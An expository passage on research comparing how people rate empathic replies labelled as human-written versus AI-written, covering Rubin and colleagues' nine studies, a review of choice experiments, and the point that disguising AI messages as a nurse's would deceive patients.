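Even a patient who trusted the machine might prefer a person's sympathy. Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received replies about their own emotional situations. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had written them. People who believed this rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Their ratings fell if they suspected, unprompted, that the human had used AI. The results held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. Hebrew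 University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), a notice about the research, adds that people found the messages more authentic when they thought a human had sent them.

The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. This suggests that people value being understood by someone who feels, and that a sentence such as "my heart aches for you" means much less to them if they think the writer feels nothing. But the label "human" also implies that somebody took the time to write, and the nine studies do not show how much of the effect came from that and how much from the belief that the writer had feelings.

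People's choices show the same preference. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent experiments, reports that people tend to prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they have to wait for it. They do so although they rate AI's words as more empathic than human ones, but they rate them lower when they think AI wrote them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most earlier experiments assigned people to a human or an AI, so those experiments could not show which people would have chosen.

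None of this is evidence that the machine understood people less accurately, because AI wrote the replies under both labels, and the label could not change how well the words fitted someone's situation. When Oded and colleagues measured accuracy, the models did at least as well as the students. A patient might reasonably want the machine to estimate his pain and a nurse to sit with him. If a hospital passed off the machine's messages as the nurse's, he might find them more comforting, but the hospital would be deceiving him, and he would probably lose some of that comfort as soon as he suspected it.
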